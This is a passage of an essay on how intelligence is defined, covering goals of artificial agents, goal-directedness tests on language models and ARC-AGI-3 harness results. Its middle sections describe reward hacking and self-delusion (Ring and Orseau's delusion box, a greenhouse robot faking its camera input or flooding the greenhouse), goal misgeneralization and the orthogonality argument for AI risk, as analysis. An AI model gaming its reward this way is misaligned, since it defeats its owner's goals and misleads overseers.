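Chen objects that children learn better than adults in many studies, so Chollet's definition would imply that people become less intelligent as they age. That implication is awkward but perhaps not absurd, since people call a quick child gifted and may not say the same of an adult who merely knows a lot. Chen also argues that the definition would make AI systems far more intelligent than people, because they can memorise hundreds of thousands of items quickly. This confuses speed with efficiency, because in Chollet's measure that many items are a lot of experience, which lowers the score however fast the system memorises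 them.

A stronger objection is that learning curves can cross. If Anna reaches 90 per cent accuracy in 10 hours and 95 per cent in 40, while Ben reaches those levels in 20 and 25, Anna is the more efficient learner when the standard is 90 per cent and Ben is when it is 95. So someone has to choose a standard of skill, just as someone has to decide how long Legg and Hutter's two agents play.

Someone also has to choose the tasks. Chollet thinks AI researchers should measure progress against human intelligence, which he regards as specialised, and he designed a set of puzzles with coloured grids to do this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure only aptitude for that class of puzzle. The test's successor, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), counts the actions a player needs to solve an interactive environment it has never seen before. This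 avoids adding up data, time and risk in different units, but it counts a careless move the same as a carefully considered one.

### Too little knowledge and too few resources

Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. His definition also covers changing the environment to suit the system, as when a person who can't get used to the cold builds a fire.

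Legg and Hutter object to including limited resources in a definition of intelligence. They think mentioning limits is unnecessary if they are an unavoidable part of reality, and that if they are avoidable, it would be odd to call an immensely capable machine unintelligent because it had plenty of computing power. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't think it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

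The rat example is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size, but Wang's definition doesn't require this division. It requires the system to cope with limits, and Legg and Hutter's formula leaves out an important one, time. The agent and the environment take turns, so an agent that thought for a century before each move would score just as well as one that made the same moves at once. A frog, however, has to catch a fly before the fly leaves. So the formula does not include limited resources, even if they are unavoidable in reality.

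AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible by Legg and Hutter's definition, but it is not intelligent by Wang's. Wang's definition excludes it because, although it begins without knowing which environment it is in, it can consider every environment and every future without running out of time. This seems too strict for measuring how well an agent would perform, but more reasonable for explaining why real minds use shortcuts, concentrate on some things and forget others.

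### An expert and a novice

Suppose a clock repairer can fix 90 of the 100 faults that clocks develop but no longer learns anything. Her new assistant can't fix any, but after he fails to fix a fault and sees the solution, he can always fix it. If the faults are equally common, she will have repaired about 90 of the first 100 clocks and he about 37. After 1,000 clocks they will be level at about 900, and after 2,000 he will lead by about 1,900 to 1,800.

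If repairing clocks is the only environment, Legg and Hutter's approach favours the expert over a short period and the novice over a long one. But it also includes other environments. If both start repairing bicycles, where her knowledge of clocks is no use, she will fix nothing and he will learn as before. So he will probably have the higher overall score, unless clocks have most of the weight.

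The novice clock repairer scores higher than the expert on Chollet's measure from the first day, even though the expert is still the better person to fix a clock. He learns to fix a new fault from every example, while more examples add nothing to her skill. She may have learned just as fast when she was young, in which case her efficiency has fallen as her skill has grown.

Under Wang's definition, the expert gets little credit for the 90 faults she knows, because she has all the knowledge she needs to fix them. She can't adapt to the other ten. The novice does adapt, and he would get credit for making sensible use of what he knew even if the repair failed. Wang differs from Chollet, who requires some gain in skill, and from Legg and Hutter, who count only the reward. If the novice's first ten clocks were all misleading, he would get credit for handling them well only under Wang's definition.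 But counting repaired clocks is much easier than judging whether someone made the best use of limited knowledge.

### Prediction as an alternative

Two recent proposals define intelligence by prediction. In *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025) object that definitions like Legg and Hutter's include little about the body and the environment. They describe intelligent behaviour in living things as adaptive control that depends on accurate prediction. For example, a tick waits on a plant until it detects butyric acid, which mammals give off, and then lets go. If a mammal is below, the tick gets a meal; otherwise it has to use energy climbing back up.

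Accuracy here has two parts, trueness and precision, and an owl hunting voles needs both. Suppose it strikes three times where it expects a vole, and the vole is always at the 10-centimetre mark. Strikes at 0, 10 and 20 centimetres are true on average but imprecise, while strikes at 14, 15 and 16 are precise but consistently wrong. Prediction can also save effort. A rat that has learned a maze often pauses at a junction, and cells in its hippocampus become active as if it were already running down one of the arms, so it can apparently try out a route without walking it.

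The tick's prediction may be accurate, but few people would call a tick intelligent for letting go of a plant. Poth and colleagues therefore emphasise transferring accurate predictions to new contexts. For example, a New Caledonian crow that uses a tool to take grubs from trees can bend a wire into a hook to reach food in an experiment. They conclude that intelligence is relative to an environment and can't be inferred from the complexity of an animal's internal model. This fits the evidence on how habitats affect learning. But to say that the crow is more intelligent than the tick, we have to compare their success over a range of environments, and again decide how much each environment counts.

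Chen also rejects definitions based on reward, partly because of the marshmallow experiment, in which children could have more marshmallows if they waited. If we measure reward at every moment, Chen argues, the greedy child who doesn't wait looks more intelligent. If we measure it only at the end, we can't tell whether a child who waited had planned to or was just lucky. This objection is weak against Legg and Hutter, who use the expected total reward. The agent that climbs the slide gives up a small reward now for a larger one later, and luck should even out over many environments.

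Chen's stronger point is that people may not want the reward on offer. Some children don't like marshmallows, and someone playing a puzzle game may care more about having fun than about scoring points. Legg and Hutter assume that every agent pursues the reward it receives, so an agent that wasn't interested in the reward would be rated less intelligent on their measure.

Chen instead defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the prediction. Prediction alone is not enough under this definition. Two people may both predict rain, but only one takes an umbrella, and a weather-forecasting system predicts rain without acting on it. Because the benefit must come from the prediction, the definition also excludes the player who survives the thirteenth round by failing to notice the pattern.

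But "benefit" brings goals back into the definition. Chen accepts that observers may disagree about what is beneficial. For example, an animal licking its wound looks intelligent to someone who thinks licking helps the wound heal, and unintelligent to someone who thinks it causes infection. This makes the judgement of intelligence depend on the observer's beliefs, even though those beliefs don't affect whether licking helps.

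One advantage of prediction over success as a basis for comparison is that the world provides a common standard. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that two minds extremely good at predicting will probably make similar predictions, but two extremely good at steering the world will often steer it to different places. A doctor and a poisoner may agree exactly about what a dose will do. We can compare their predictions without knowing what either wants, but we can't tell whether giving the dose was a success until we know the goal.

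## Artificial agents with objectives specified inside them

An agent's goal should be easiest to identify when the agent is artificial, because an engineer can write it into the program for anyone to read. But engineers can give an agent an objective in several ways, and "achieving its goals" means something different in each.

### Five kinds of objective

The owner of a robot that looks after greenhouse tomatoes could send it a reward each evening, higher for a better crop, and program it to maximize the total reward. The robot then achieves its goal by earning a high total, which is the only kind of success that Legg and Hutter's formula measures.

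The owner could instead program the robot to use its cameras to estimate what is in the greenhouse, and to give the estimate one point for each ripe tomato. This scoring rule is a utility function over the robot's model of the world. On the natural reading, the robot achieves its goal if the greenhouse really contains many ripe tomatoes. If it mistakes red balloons for tomatoes, it will calculate a high score but fail to achieve its goal.

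A robot can also have built-in drives, such as keeping its battery between 20 and 80 per cent. Any charge within that range meets the goal equally well. A mammal regulates its temperature by the same kind of feedback as a thermostat, as Poth and colleagues point out, but it has more ways to correct its temperature, such as narrowing the blood vessels in its skin, shivering or walking into the sun.

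Some agents generate goals for themselves. With an hour to spare, the robot might try to open the tool cupboard because it can't yet predict what will happen when it pulls the handle. Barto, Singh and Lewis trace this approach to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on artificial curiosity in the early 1990s, in which the agent produces its own reward signals. If the robot finds that the cupboard is locked, it has failed if we judge it by whether it opens the cupboard, but succeeded if we judge it by whether it learns something from trying.

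Training can also produce a goal that nobody wrote down. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, still getting past the obstacles. Whether the agent succeeded depends on whether its goal was the coin or the end of the level, which its program does not specify.

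### Rewards and what they are for

The definition of intelligence as adaptability seems to cover all five kinds of objective, because it concerns how well an agent reaches its goals, not how it got them. Coelho Mollo's description of intelligence is also neutral about where goals come from, and he allows that a goal can guide a system that doesn't explicitly represent it.

Animals did not choose their basic drives either. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) conclude in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that all rewards are internal, contrary to the usual picture in which they come from an agent's surroundings. Food is outside an animal, but the signal that makes eating rewarding arises inside it, for example in its dopamine system. They also conclude that evolution built in the primary rewards because these helped the animal's ancestors reproduce, and they think the rewards of play and exploration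 probably have the same origin.

To find out which rewards evolution should favour, they simulated an animal that lived for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 squares. Food was in one corner and water in another, and the corners varied from one life to the next, so each animal had to learn where they were. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to its fitness, but the animal could not eat while thirsty. After a drink, it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

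Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 ways of rewarding the animal for being hungry or thirsty. These rewards produced the highest fitness:

| State of the animal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1.0 |
| Neither | 0.5 |

A hungry animal therefore received slightly less reward, by 0.04, if it was also thirsty. Every set of rewards that beat the best one based on fitness alone included some penalty of this kind. But the penalty had to be the right size. For some animals, not being thirsty was so rewarding that it got in the way of eating, and they were less fit even though they avoided thirst far more of the time.

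An animal that almost never goes thirsty may do very well by its own rewards but have low evolutionary fitness. If intelligence is success at one's own goals, then we should judge the animal by its rewards, and the same should hold for a machine.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis make the same distinction between a designer's goals and the goals inside the agent. They argue that a designer can get better results from a limited agent by choosing its internal rewards well. If the greenhouse robot can plan only a minute ahead, for example, a reward for ripe tomatoes gives it no reason to water a seedling. Adding a small reward for damp soil could get the owner more tomatoes.

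### Borrowed goals

A critic could accept all this and still say that the goal belongs to the owner, who wants tomatoes, and that the robot is just an elaborate tool for watering them. Coelho Mollo mentions a related requirement that some philosophers place on cognition, which is that its states must not get their meaning only from someone else's intentions. The word "eggs" on a shopping list is about eggs because a shopper uses it that way. Perhaps a number in the robot's program is about tomatoes only because the owner meant it to be.

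However, a goal that comes from someone else can still be one's own. A child may start practising the piano because her parents insist, and end up caring about it more than they do. A robot's goal can also conflict with its owner's. If the owner makes the reward for damp soil too large, the robot may flood the greenhouse, and find another tap when he turns off the first. He never wanted a flood, so the robot could hardly have borrowed that goal from him.

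The objection is stronger when it concerns who does the adapting, which is why Kenton and colleagues counted a thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. Likewise, most of the adaptability is the owner's if he has to reprogram the robot for each new pest, but it is the robot's if the robot finds its own way to deal with the pest, even though the owner chose the goal.

### Goals and self-maintaining organisms

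Barandiaran and Rama have a deeper reason for doubting that machines have goals. They think goals exist only where success and failure have consequences for the system itself, as they do in an organism. The liver and lungs depend on the heart to pump blood, and the heart depends on them, so a heart that stops pumping has failed by a standard we can explain without appealing to evolutionary history.

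They extend this idea to behaviour. A habit maintains itself because performing it makes it easier to perform again. An agent requires a large network of habits, which can support or undermine one another and together form an identity that the agent's actions help to preserve. The agent's particular goals ultimately serve this network.

A robot that stops when its task is complete may only have reached the end of a list of instructions. If the task fails, it can record the failure and halt, and nothing else follows. Barandiaran and Rama say that such a robot is indifferent to the outcome. But an animal that gives up turns to another goal that makes sense given the first, and the failure may leave it frustrated or relieved.

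This is a plausible account of what it takes for something to matter to an agent, but it is less clear that intelligence requires anything to matter. Suppose two greenhouse robots run the same program, but one has to sell its tomatoes to pay for its electricity. Only that robot's work keeps it running, yet both would deal equally well with a drought or a new pest. Coelho Mollo thinks that if cognition turned out to require self-maintenance, some systems might be intelligent without being cognitive.

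People also pursue goals that damage them. A hunger striker acts against the needs of his body, although Barandiaran and Rama could reply that he is preserving the commitments that make him who he is. But if preserving a network of habits and commitments is enough, a machine might do it too. They think such networks rest on a living body, yet they describe how habits maintain themselves without mentioning metabolism. So their argument may exclude a robot that merely halts without excluding artificial agents in general.

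### Changing one's own goals

Another objection is that an agent with a fixed objective has limited intelligence, however well it pursues that objective. Poth and colleagues say that a changing environment may require a system to change its own goals and go beyond the narrow ones it was designed for. In *Open-Ended Intelligence* (2017), David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas describe intelligence as a process of self-organisation through which agents form, and reject the idea that it is competence at a goal or problem given in advance.

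They are right that goals develop, as nobody is born wanting to be a botanist. But many changes of goal are changes of means. If blight kills the tomatoes and the robot plants beans, it has given up one goal, but perhaps to reach a higher one, such as providing food.

Barandiaran and Rama give an example of such nested goals. A guest at a party wants a ginger ale, looks in the fridge and the pantry, and then tries a shop and a café. If the café had none either, he could have something else, because the drink was partly a way of feeling at ease among friends. An agent with a single fixed objective can change its lower goals in this way as often as it needs to.

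A change in the highest goal is harder to assess, because there is no further goal for it to serve. A robot that replaced every goal it failed to reach with whatever it had just done would always count as successful. So anyone who treats changing goals as part of intelligence needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones.

In their definition of adaptive behaviour, Poth and colleagues call an artificial system well adapted if it is likely to persist and to replicate or pass on information. By this standard, a computer virus that copies itself onto a million machines is very well adapted, though few people would call it intelligent for that reason. Weinbaum and Veitas do not measure agents against a fixed goal, but without one it is hard to see how we could say which of two agents is more intelligent.

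### Meeting an objective cheaply

A designer can make success certain by choosing an easy enough objective. A robot that has to keep its battery charge between 0 and 100 per cent can't fail. If intelligence were simply the proportion of circumstances in which an agent reaches its goal, this robot would be more intelligent than any scientist.

One way to avoid this result is to compare the agent with one that acts at random. If random actions also keep the battery in range, the robot's success is no evidence of its intelligence. The robot also never changes its method to overcome an obstacle, so we have little reason to say that it has a goal.

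An agent can also make a difficult objective easy by interfering with its own inputs. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined four extremely capable agents, similar to AIXI, and gave each a "delusion box" that let it choose its own observations:

- An agent that seeks reward would use the box to show itself the highest reward.
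- An agent that seeks some particular goal would show itself that it had reached the goal.
- An agent that tries to predict its observations would make them completely predictable.
- An agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box, because it can learn nothing about the world from observations it has made up.

Something similar happens in animals. In experiments that began in the 1950s, rats pressed a lever thousands of times an hour to stimulate certain parts of their own brains.

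Whether an agent has a reason to deceive itself depends on how its designer specified the objective. Suppose the greenhouse robot can grow 30 tomatoes by working, or it can tape a photograph of 100 tomatoes over its camera and let all but 5 of the real ones die. If its reward is the number of tomatoes the camera shows, the photograph earns 100 and work earns 30. If it instead scores each plan by how many real tomatoes it predicts the plan will produce, the photograph scores only 5, so the robot will choose to work. Bill Hibbard proposed this kind of solution in *Model-Based Utility Functions* (2012). It depends on the robot having a model good enough to distinguish a photograph of tomatoes from real ones.

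The robot that tapes up the photograph seems stupid judged by its owner's goal, but it has achieved its own goal better than a robot that does the work. If the owner takes the photograph down, the robot may find another way to fool the camera. If intelligence is adaptability in achieving one's own goals, this behaviour is intelligent.

An agent that deceives itself would still need to watch the world and respond to it if its program could be damaged, even though it no longer did anything its designer wanted. A robot that could see only its photograph, for example, would not notice a fire, and the fire would end its reward. Ring and Orseau concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, a reward-seeking agent whose program could be damaged would behave just like one whose only task was to survive.

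### Intelligence with almost any goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He saw nothing paradoxical in a highly intelligent machine whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on a beach or to calculate the digits of pi.

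Singh and colleagues' simulation illustrates the idea on a small scale, since the same learning method worked with thousands of different rewards. If intelligence is success at one's goals, whatever they are, Bostrom's thesis is close to being true by definition. The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple machine could not represent a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Evolution and engineers both favour some goals over others, so the agents that exist may have a much narrower range of goals.

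In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that Bostrom's thesis, that intelligence can go with any goal, relies on a narrow notion of intelligence. The thesis is one premise of an argument that superintelligent machines would threaten humanity. Another premise is that machines will surpass human general intelligence, which Müller and Cannon say includes the ability to ask whether one's goals are worth pursuing. A machine with this ability might reject its goal, while one skilled only at finding means to its goal would not have general intelligence in this sense.

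Müller and Cannon are right that the argument needs the same notion of intelligence throughout. But an agent can question its goals and still keep them. If the machine that counts sand asks whether it should stop, it may notice that stopping would leave sand uncounted, which is a reason to continue given its present goals. To conclude that the machine would change its mind, Müller and Cannon would need to show that reflection leads intelligent agents towards better goals, whatever goals they start with. Some philosophers believe this, but it is a substantial claim about ethics and motivation, and defining intelligence as adaptability does not help to establish it.

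### Many goals for the same behaviour

If an intelligent agent could have almost any goal, an apparent failure might be the perfect pursuit of a strange goal. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed how serious this problem is in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They treated behaviour as the result of a reward function and a "planner", the rule by which the agent turns its rewards into actions. Many different pairs of reward function and planner produce exactly the same behaviour.

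Two actions are enough to show this. On a hot day, the greenhouse robot can open the window, which would save the plants, or leave it shut, and it leaves it shut. At least four explanations fit:

- It is trying to keep the plants alive, and always chooses the worst action for its goal.
- It is trying to kill the plants, and always chooses the best action for its goal.
- It has no goal, and always leaves the window shut.
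- It is trying to keep the plants alive and chooses well, but its thermometer is broken and it takes the day to be cold.

The problem is worse for an agent that is only fairly consistent. Economists and computer scientists often assume that the probability of choosing one action over another depends on how much the agent prefers it, u, and on how reliably the agent acts on its preferences, β:

P(open) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−βu))

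We can't tell how competent the robot is from its behaviour alone. Suppose it opens the window on 80 per cent of hot days. This requires only that β × u, its reliability times its preference, be about 1.39. The robot could have a preference of 1 and a reliability of 1.39, or a preference of 10 and a reliability of 0.139. It could also have a preference of −1 and a reliability of −1.39, in which case it prefers the window shut but usually opens it.

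Armstrong and Mindermann argued that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. "Choose the action with the highest score" and "choose the action with the lowest score" are about equally short, and reversing the sign of every score adds very little to an explanation's length. "Always leave the window shut" is shorter than either. Orseau and colleagues got sensible answers by favoring simplicity, but they had assumed nearly optimal agents with only four possible goals.

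Experiments can rule out some explanations. If an engineer rewires the window so that opening it heats the greenhouse, a robot that always leaves it shut will still leave it shut, while a robot that is trying to kill the plants will now open it. A robot that is trying to keep the plants alive but always chooses the worst action will also open it, so this experiment can't distinguish the last two robots.

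Other assumptions would narrow the choice further. If we assume that the robot never systematically acts against its own goal, we can rule out negative values of β. If we then know how reliably it acts in other tasks, and assume that it is equally reliable here, we can work out how strong its preference is. We also need to know what it believes, or at least whether its thermometer works.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything relevant, pursues its goal optimally and does so equally well in new environments, and if the observer is free to design those environments. They think these strong assumptions are unlikely to hold for language models.

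Some of these ambiguities matter less for judging an agent's intelligence than for finding out what it wants. An agent that reliably chooses the worst action in changing circumstances has to know as much as one that always chooses the best. A chess program that loses every game may be bad at chess, but if it loses even to opponents who are trying to lose, it must be skilled, whether its goal is to lose or it is acting against a goal of winning.

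### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun to test whether language models pursue the goals that people give them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate a model's willingness to pursue a goal from its ability to reach it. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

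goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent of the block's height. If one block is 10 cm tall and another is 9.5 cm, a single measurement of each puts them in the wrong order about 36 per cent of the time. Averaging 25 measurements of each reduces this to about 3.5 per cent. A model that takes many measurements should therefore do much better than one that takes few.

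To estimate what a model could have achieved, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to find the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. If the average tower height was 15 cm for random towers, 17 cm for the simulated builder and 16.5 cm for the model, the model would score 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

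They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not, and built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

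The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do. Developers have since released much more capable models, so these scores don't show how current models would perform.

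The method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming that a model uses its full abilities on a short task. Everitt and colleagues found this assumption plausible but could not guarantee it. They also measured only how well models pursued the goals in their prompts. Developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing those goals very well.

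Arghal and colleagues examined a model's internal workings as well as its behavior. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, move one step at a time through mazes written as text. The text showed the whole maze, including the square the model had to reach. All its moves were optimal in mazes without internal walls, and about two-thirds were optimal in the mazes with the most walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change its performance.

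The researchers also put keys in some mazes. When the model needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, so the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Its behaviour might reflect a slight attraction to a goal nobody specified or a mistaken belief that the key would help with the goal in the prompt, and the moves alone don't show which.

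To find out how the model represented the maze, they trained a small network to identify the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The network was correct about 70 per cent of the time, and usually placed the goal close to its true position. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct in the reconstructed one. Many of the model's failures may therefore have come from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

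This is independent evidence about beliefs, which behaviour can't provide, but it is still weak. Some mistakes would fit an inaccurate map by chance. About 87 per cent of the model's moves fitted the real maze, compared with 82.5 per cent for the reconstructed one, which is surprising if the reconstructed map was guiding them. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred map to one position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed for several possible positions, the reconstructed maps fitted better than the real maze, though allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as correct. When they altered the model's activity in a single layer, at the points where they had read the map, its moves did not change, so it is not yet clear that the model uses the map.

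## Artificial systems that learn in training but are fixed in use

The language model that picked up useless keys in Arghal and colleagues' mazes would do so again, because nothing that happened in the mazes changed its parameters, the numbers that determine how a neural network turns input into output. Developers set these numbers, often billions of them, during training and usually leave them fixed while people use the model.

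A language model's training begins with predicting the next piece of a text. An algorithm works out how the error would change if each parameter were slightly larger, and moves the parameter in the direction that reduces the error:

new value = old value − step size × slope of the error

With a slope of 0.5 and a step size of 0.01, the parameter falls by 0.005. In later stages of training, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, and the algorithm makes the kinds of answer that succeeded more likely. In use, the finished model calculates its answers in the same way, but no algorithm adjusts the parameters afterwards.

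### Three candidates for the individual's learning

Suppose a gardener asks a model for help with her greenhouse. Because of its training, it can tell her how much water tomatoes need. During the conversation she mentions that her tap sticks, and it allows for this in its later advice. It may also save a note about the tap for next week. The training, the adjustment and the note could each count as learning.

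If the individual is the system in a single conversation, training resembles evolution, because it fixes the system's dispositions before the conversation begins, and thousands of other conversations start from the same ones. But natural selection works by some organisms reproducing more than others, while training corrects each parameter using a measured error, which is more like learning. If the individual is the model as a whole, training is part of its own past, as school is part of an adult's. This comparison also fails, because an animal acts and learns throughout its life, while most models stop learning in this way before anyone uses them.

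In-context learning occurs when a trained model improves at a task by using material in its current input, with its parameters unchanged. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a network on examples from many linear functions, then fixed its parameters and gave it examples from a new function. It predicted further values of that function about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method. Jane Wang and colleagues reported a similar result in 2018 with a simulated version of Harlow's task. After long training, and with its parameters fixed, their network chose correctly between two new objects from the second trial on, as Harlow's monkeys did.

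Change within a conversation is the closest of the three to learning within a lifetime, since what happens to the system changes what it does next. But the change disappears when the conversation ends, and learning should last. It need not last forever, since slime moulds lost their tolerance of quinine after two days and had still learned. If the individual is the system in one conversation, the change can last for the rest of its existence, but if it is the model that holds all the conversations, it learns nothing from any of them.

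Notes and memory files do last between sessions. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test in which language models controlled a simulated robot. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before facing scenes with a different layout and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 trials, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

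The researchers found that grasping was a persistent problem, and a good grip is hard to describe in writing. Someone who practises picking up wet shirts gets better in ways she could not describe, much as H.M. improved at mirror drawing without remembering that he had done it. A model with a file of notes is in nearly the opposite position, because it can consult a record of last week's attempts but those attempts have not made its movements more skilful. Notes also differ from both evolution and individual learning because a different model can read the same file and benefit immediately, as Dennett's Gregorian creatures benefit from their neighbours.

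### Sutton's objection

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks that language models lack something essential. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he started from McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which concerns achieving goals. His argument was roughly this:

1. An agent with a goal can find out whether what it did was right, because some results are better for that goal than others.
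2. A language model learns to predict what a person would say, and does not learn what will happen in the world if it acts.
3. In use, it therefore has no standard for judging its own actions, and an unexpected result does not change it.
4. The world contains far too many particulars for anyone to teach them all in advance, so an intelligent system has to learn as it goes along.

Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, had described their alternative that April in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own interactions, over months or years, with rewards based on the consequences of their actions. For example, if an expert rates cake recipes without baking them, a system trained on the ratings can learn only what the expert already believes. If people instead eat the cakes and report how they taste, the system may discover a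 good recipe that the expert would have rejected.

The second premise describes the first stage of training better than the later ones, in which a model may write a program and receive a reward if it works. Patel challenged the third premise, pointing out that a model working on a maths problem will sometimes abandon a failing approach and try another, so it does show flexibility within its context. Sutton was not persuaded. The example also somewhat favours Patel's argument, because the model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and can do all the work in writing. A better test would put the model in an unfamiliar environment where it has to act to get information.

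### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, released in March 2026, does this with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has at most seven types of action, including undoing the last move. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. The prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but it does not explain what counts as winning, so the player has to discover both the goal and the rules. Each game has several levels that build on one another. To limit success by luck, the designers wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

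The score depends on how many actions the player takes:

level score = (human baseline ÷ player's actions)²

The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game. A model that takes 40 actions where the baseline is 20 gets 25 per cent for that level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. A model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent. If it had taken twice as many actions on those levels, it would score 10 per cent.

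According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them completed. Humans can therefore solve 100 per cent of the games, but the average person does not score 100 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay records that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but an average well below 100 per cent follows from how the designers chose the games.

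The best model at the benchmark's release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, according to the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the provider's. A harness is the software that presents the game to the model, passes on its moves and determines what the model retains between moves.

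With the second harness and the most reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Neither harness changes the model's parameters, so Astra discovered the rules and goals of unfamiliar games entirely through in-context learning. This is strong evidence against Sutton's third premise, at least over the length of a game.

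The games still leave out a lot. ARC Prize notes that they are deterministic and have fixed goals, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The score also doesn't account for the cost of reasoning. ARC Prize's standard run with the most reasoning cost about $26,000, or about $475 for each of the 55 games, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each they completed.

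The scores also don't show how much Astra had practised on similar games in training. The designers kept the test games private and made them different from the public ones, but they had seen signs that training on public puzzles helped models with the earlier ARC tests. For example, Gemini 3 had used the correct code numbers for the colours, though nobody had told it what they were. If a model has trained on thousands of similar games, its success owes more to its "ancestry", and it would get less credit on Chollet's measure.

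People and models may also explore differently. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played. It found that both people and models often tested hypotheses, but people explored without a definite hypothesis more often than models did. A model that takes as many actions as people do therefore does not necessarily learn in the same way.

### What the harness adds

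The two headline figures for Astra come from different settings for how much it reasoned. ARC Prize's full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness (%) | Provider's harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The provider's harness did far better than the standard one at every setting. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports, Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the provider's harness than with maximum reasoning in the standard one.

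The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves. The provider's harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI had found in July that these two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The official harness at that time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is room for at most 42 full pictures of the grid, even at one character per square. Sol had a list of its recent moves but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game repeatedly.

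Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* distrusted the higher score because of the gap, and attributed Astra's records to heavy prompt optimisation. But the harness that ARC Prize describes lets the model keep what it has worked out for itself, without giving it advice about the games. The people who set the human baseline could also use their memories, so the provider's harness seems fairer for comparing models with them. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, and it also usefully tests whether a model can decide what will be worth remembering.

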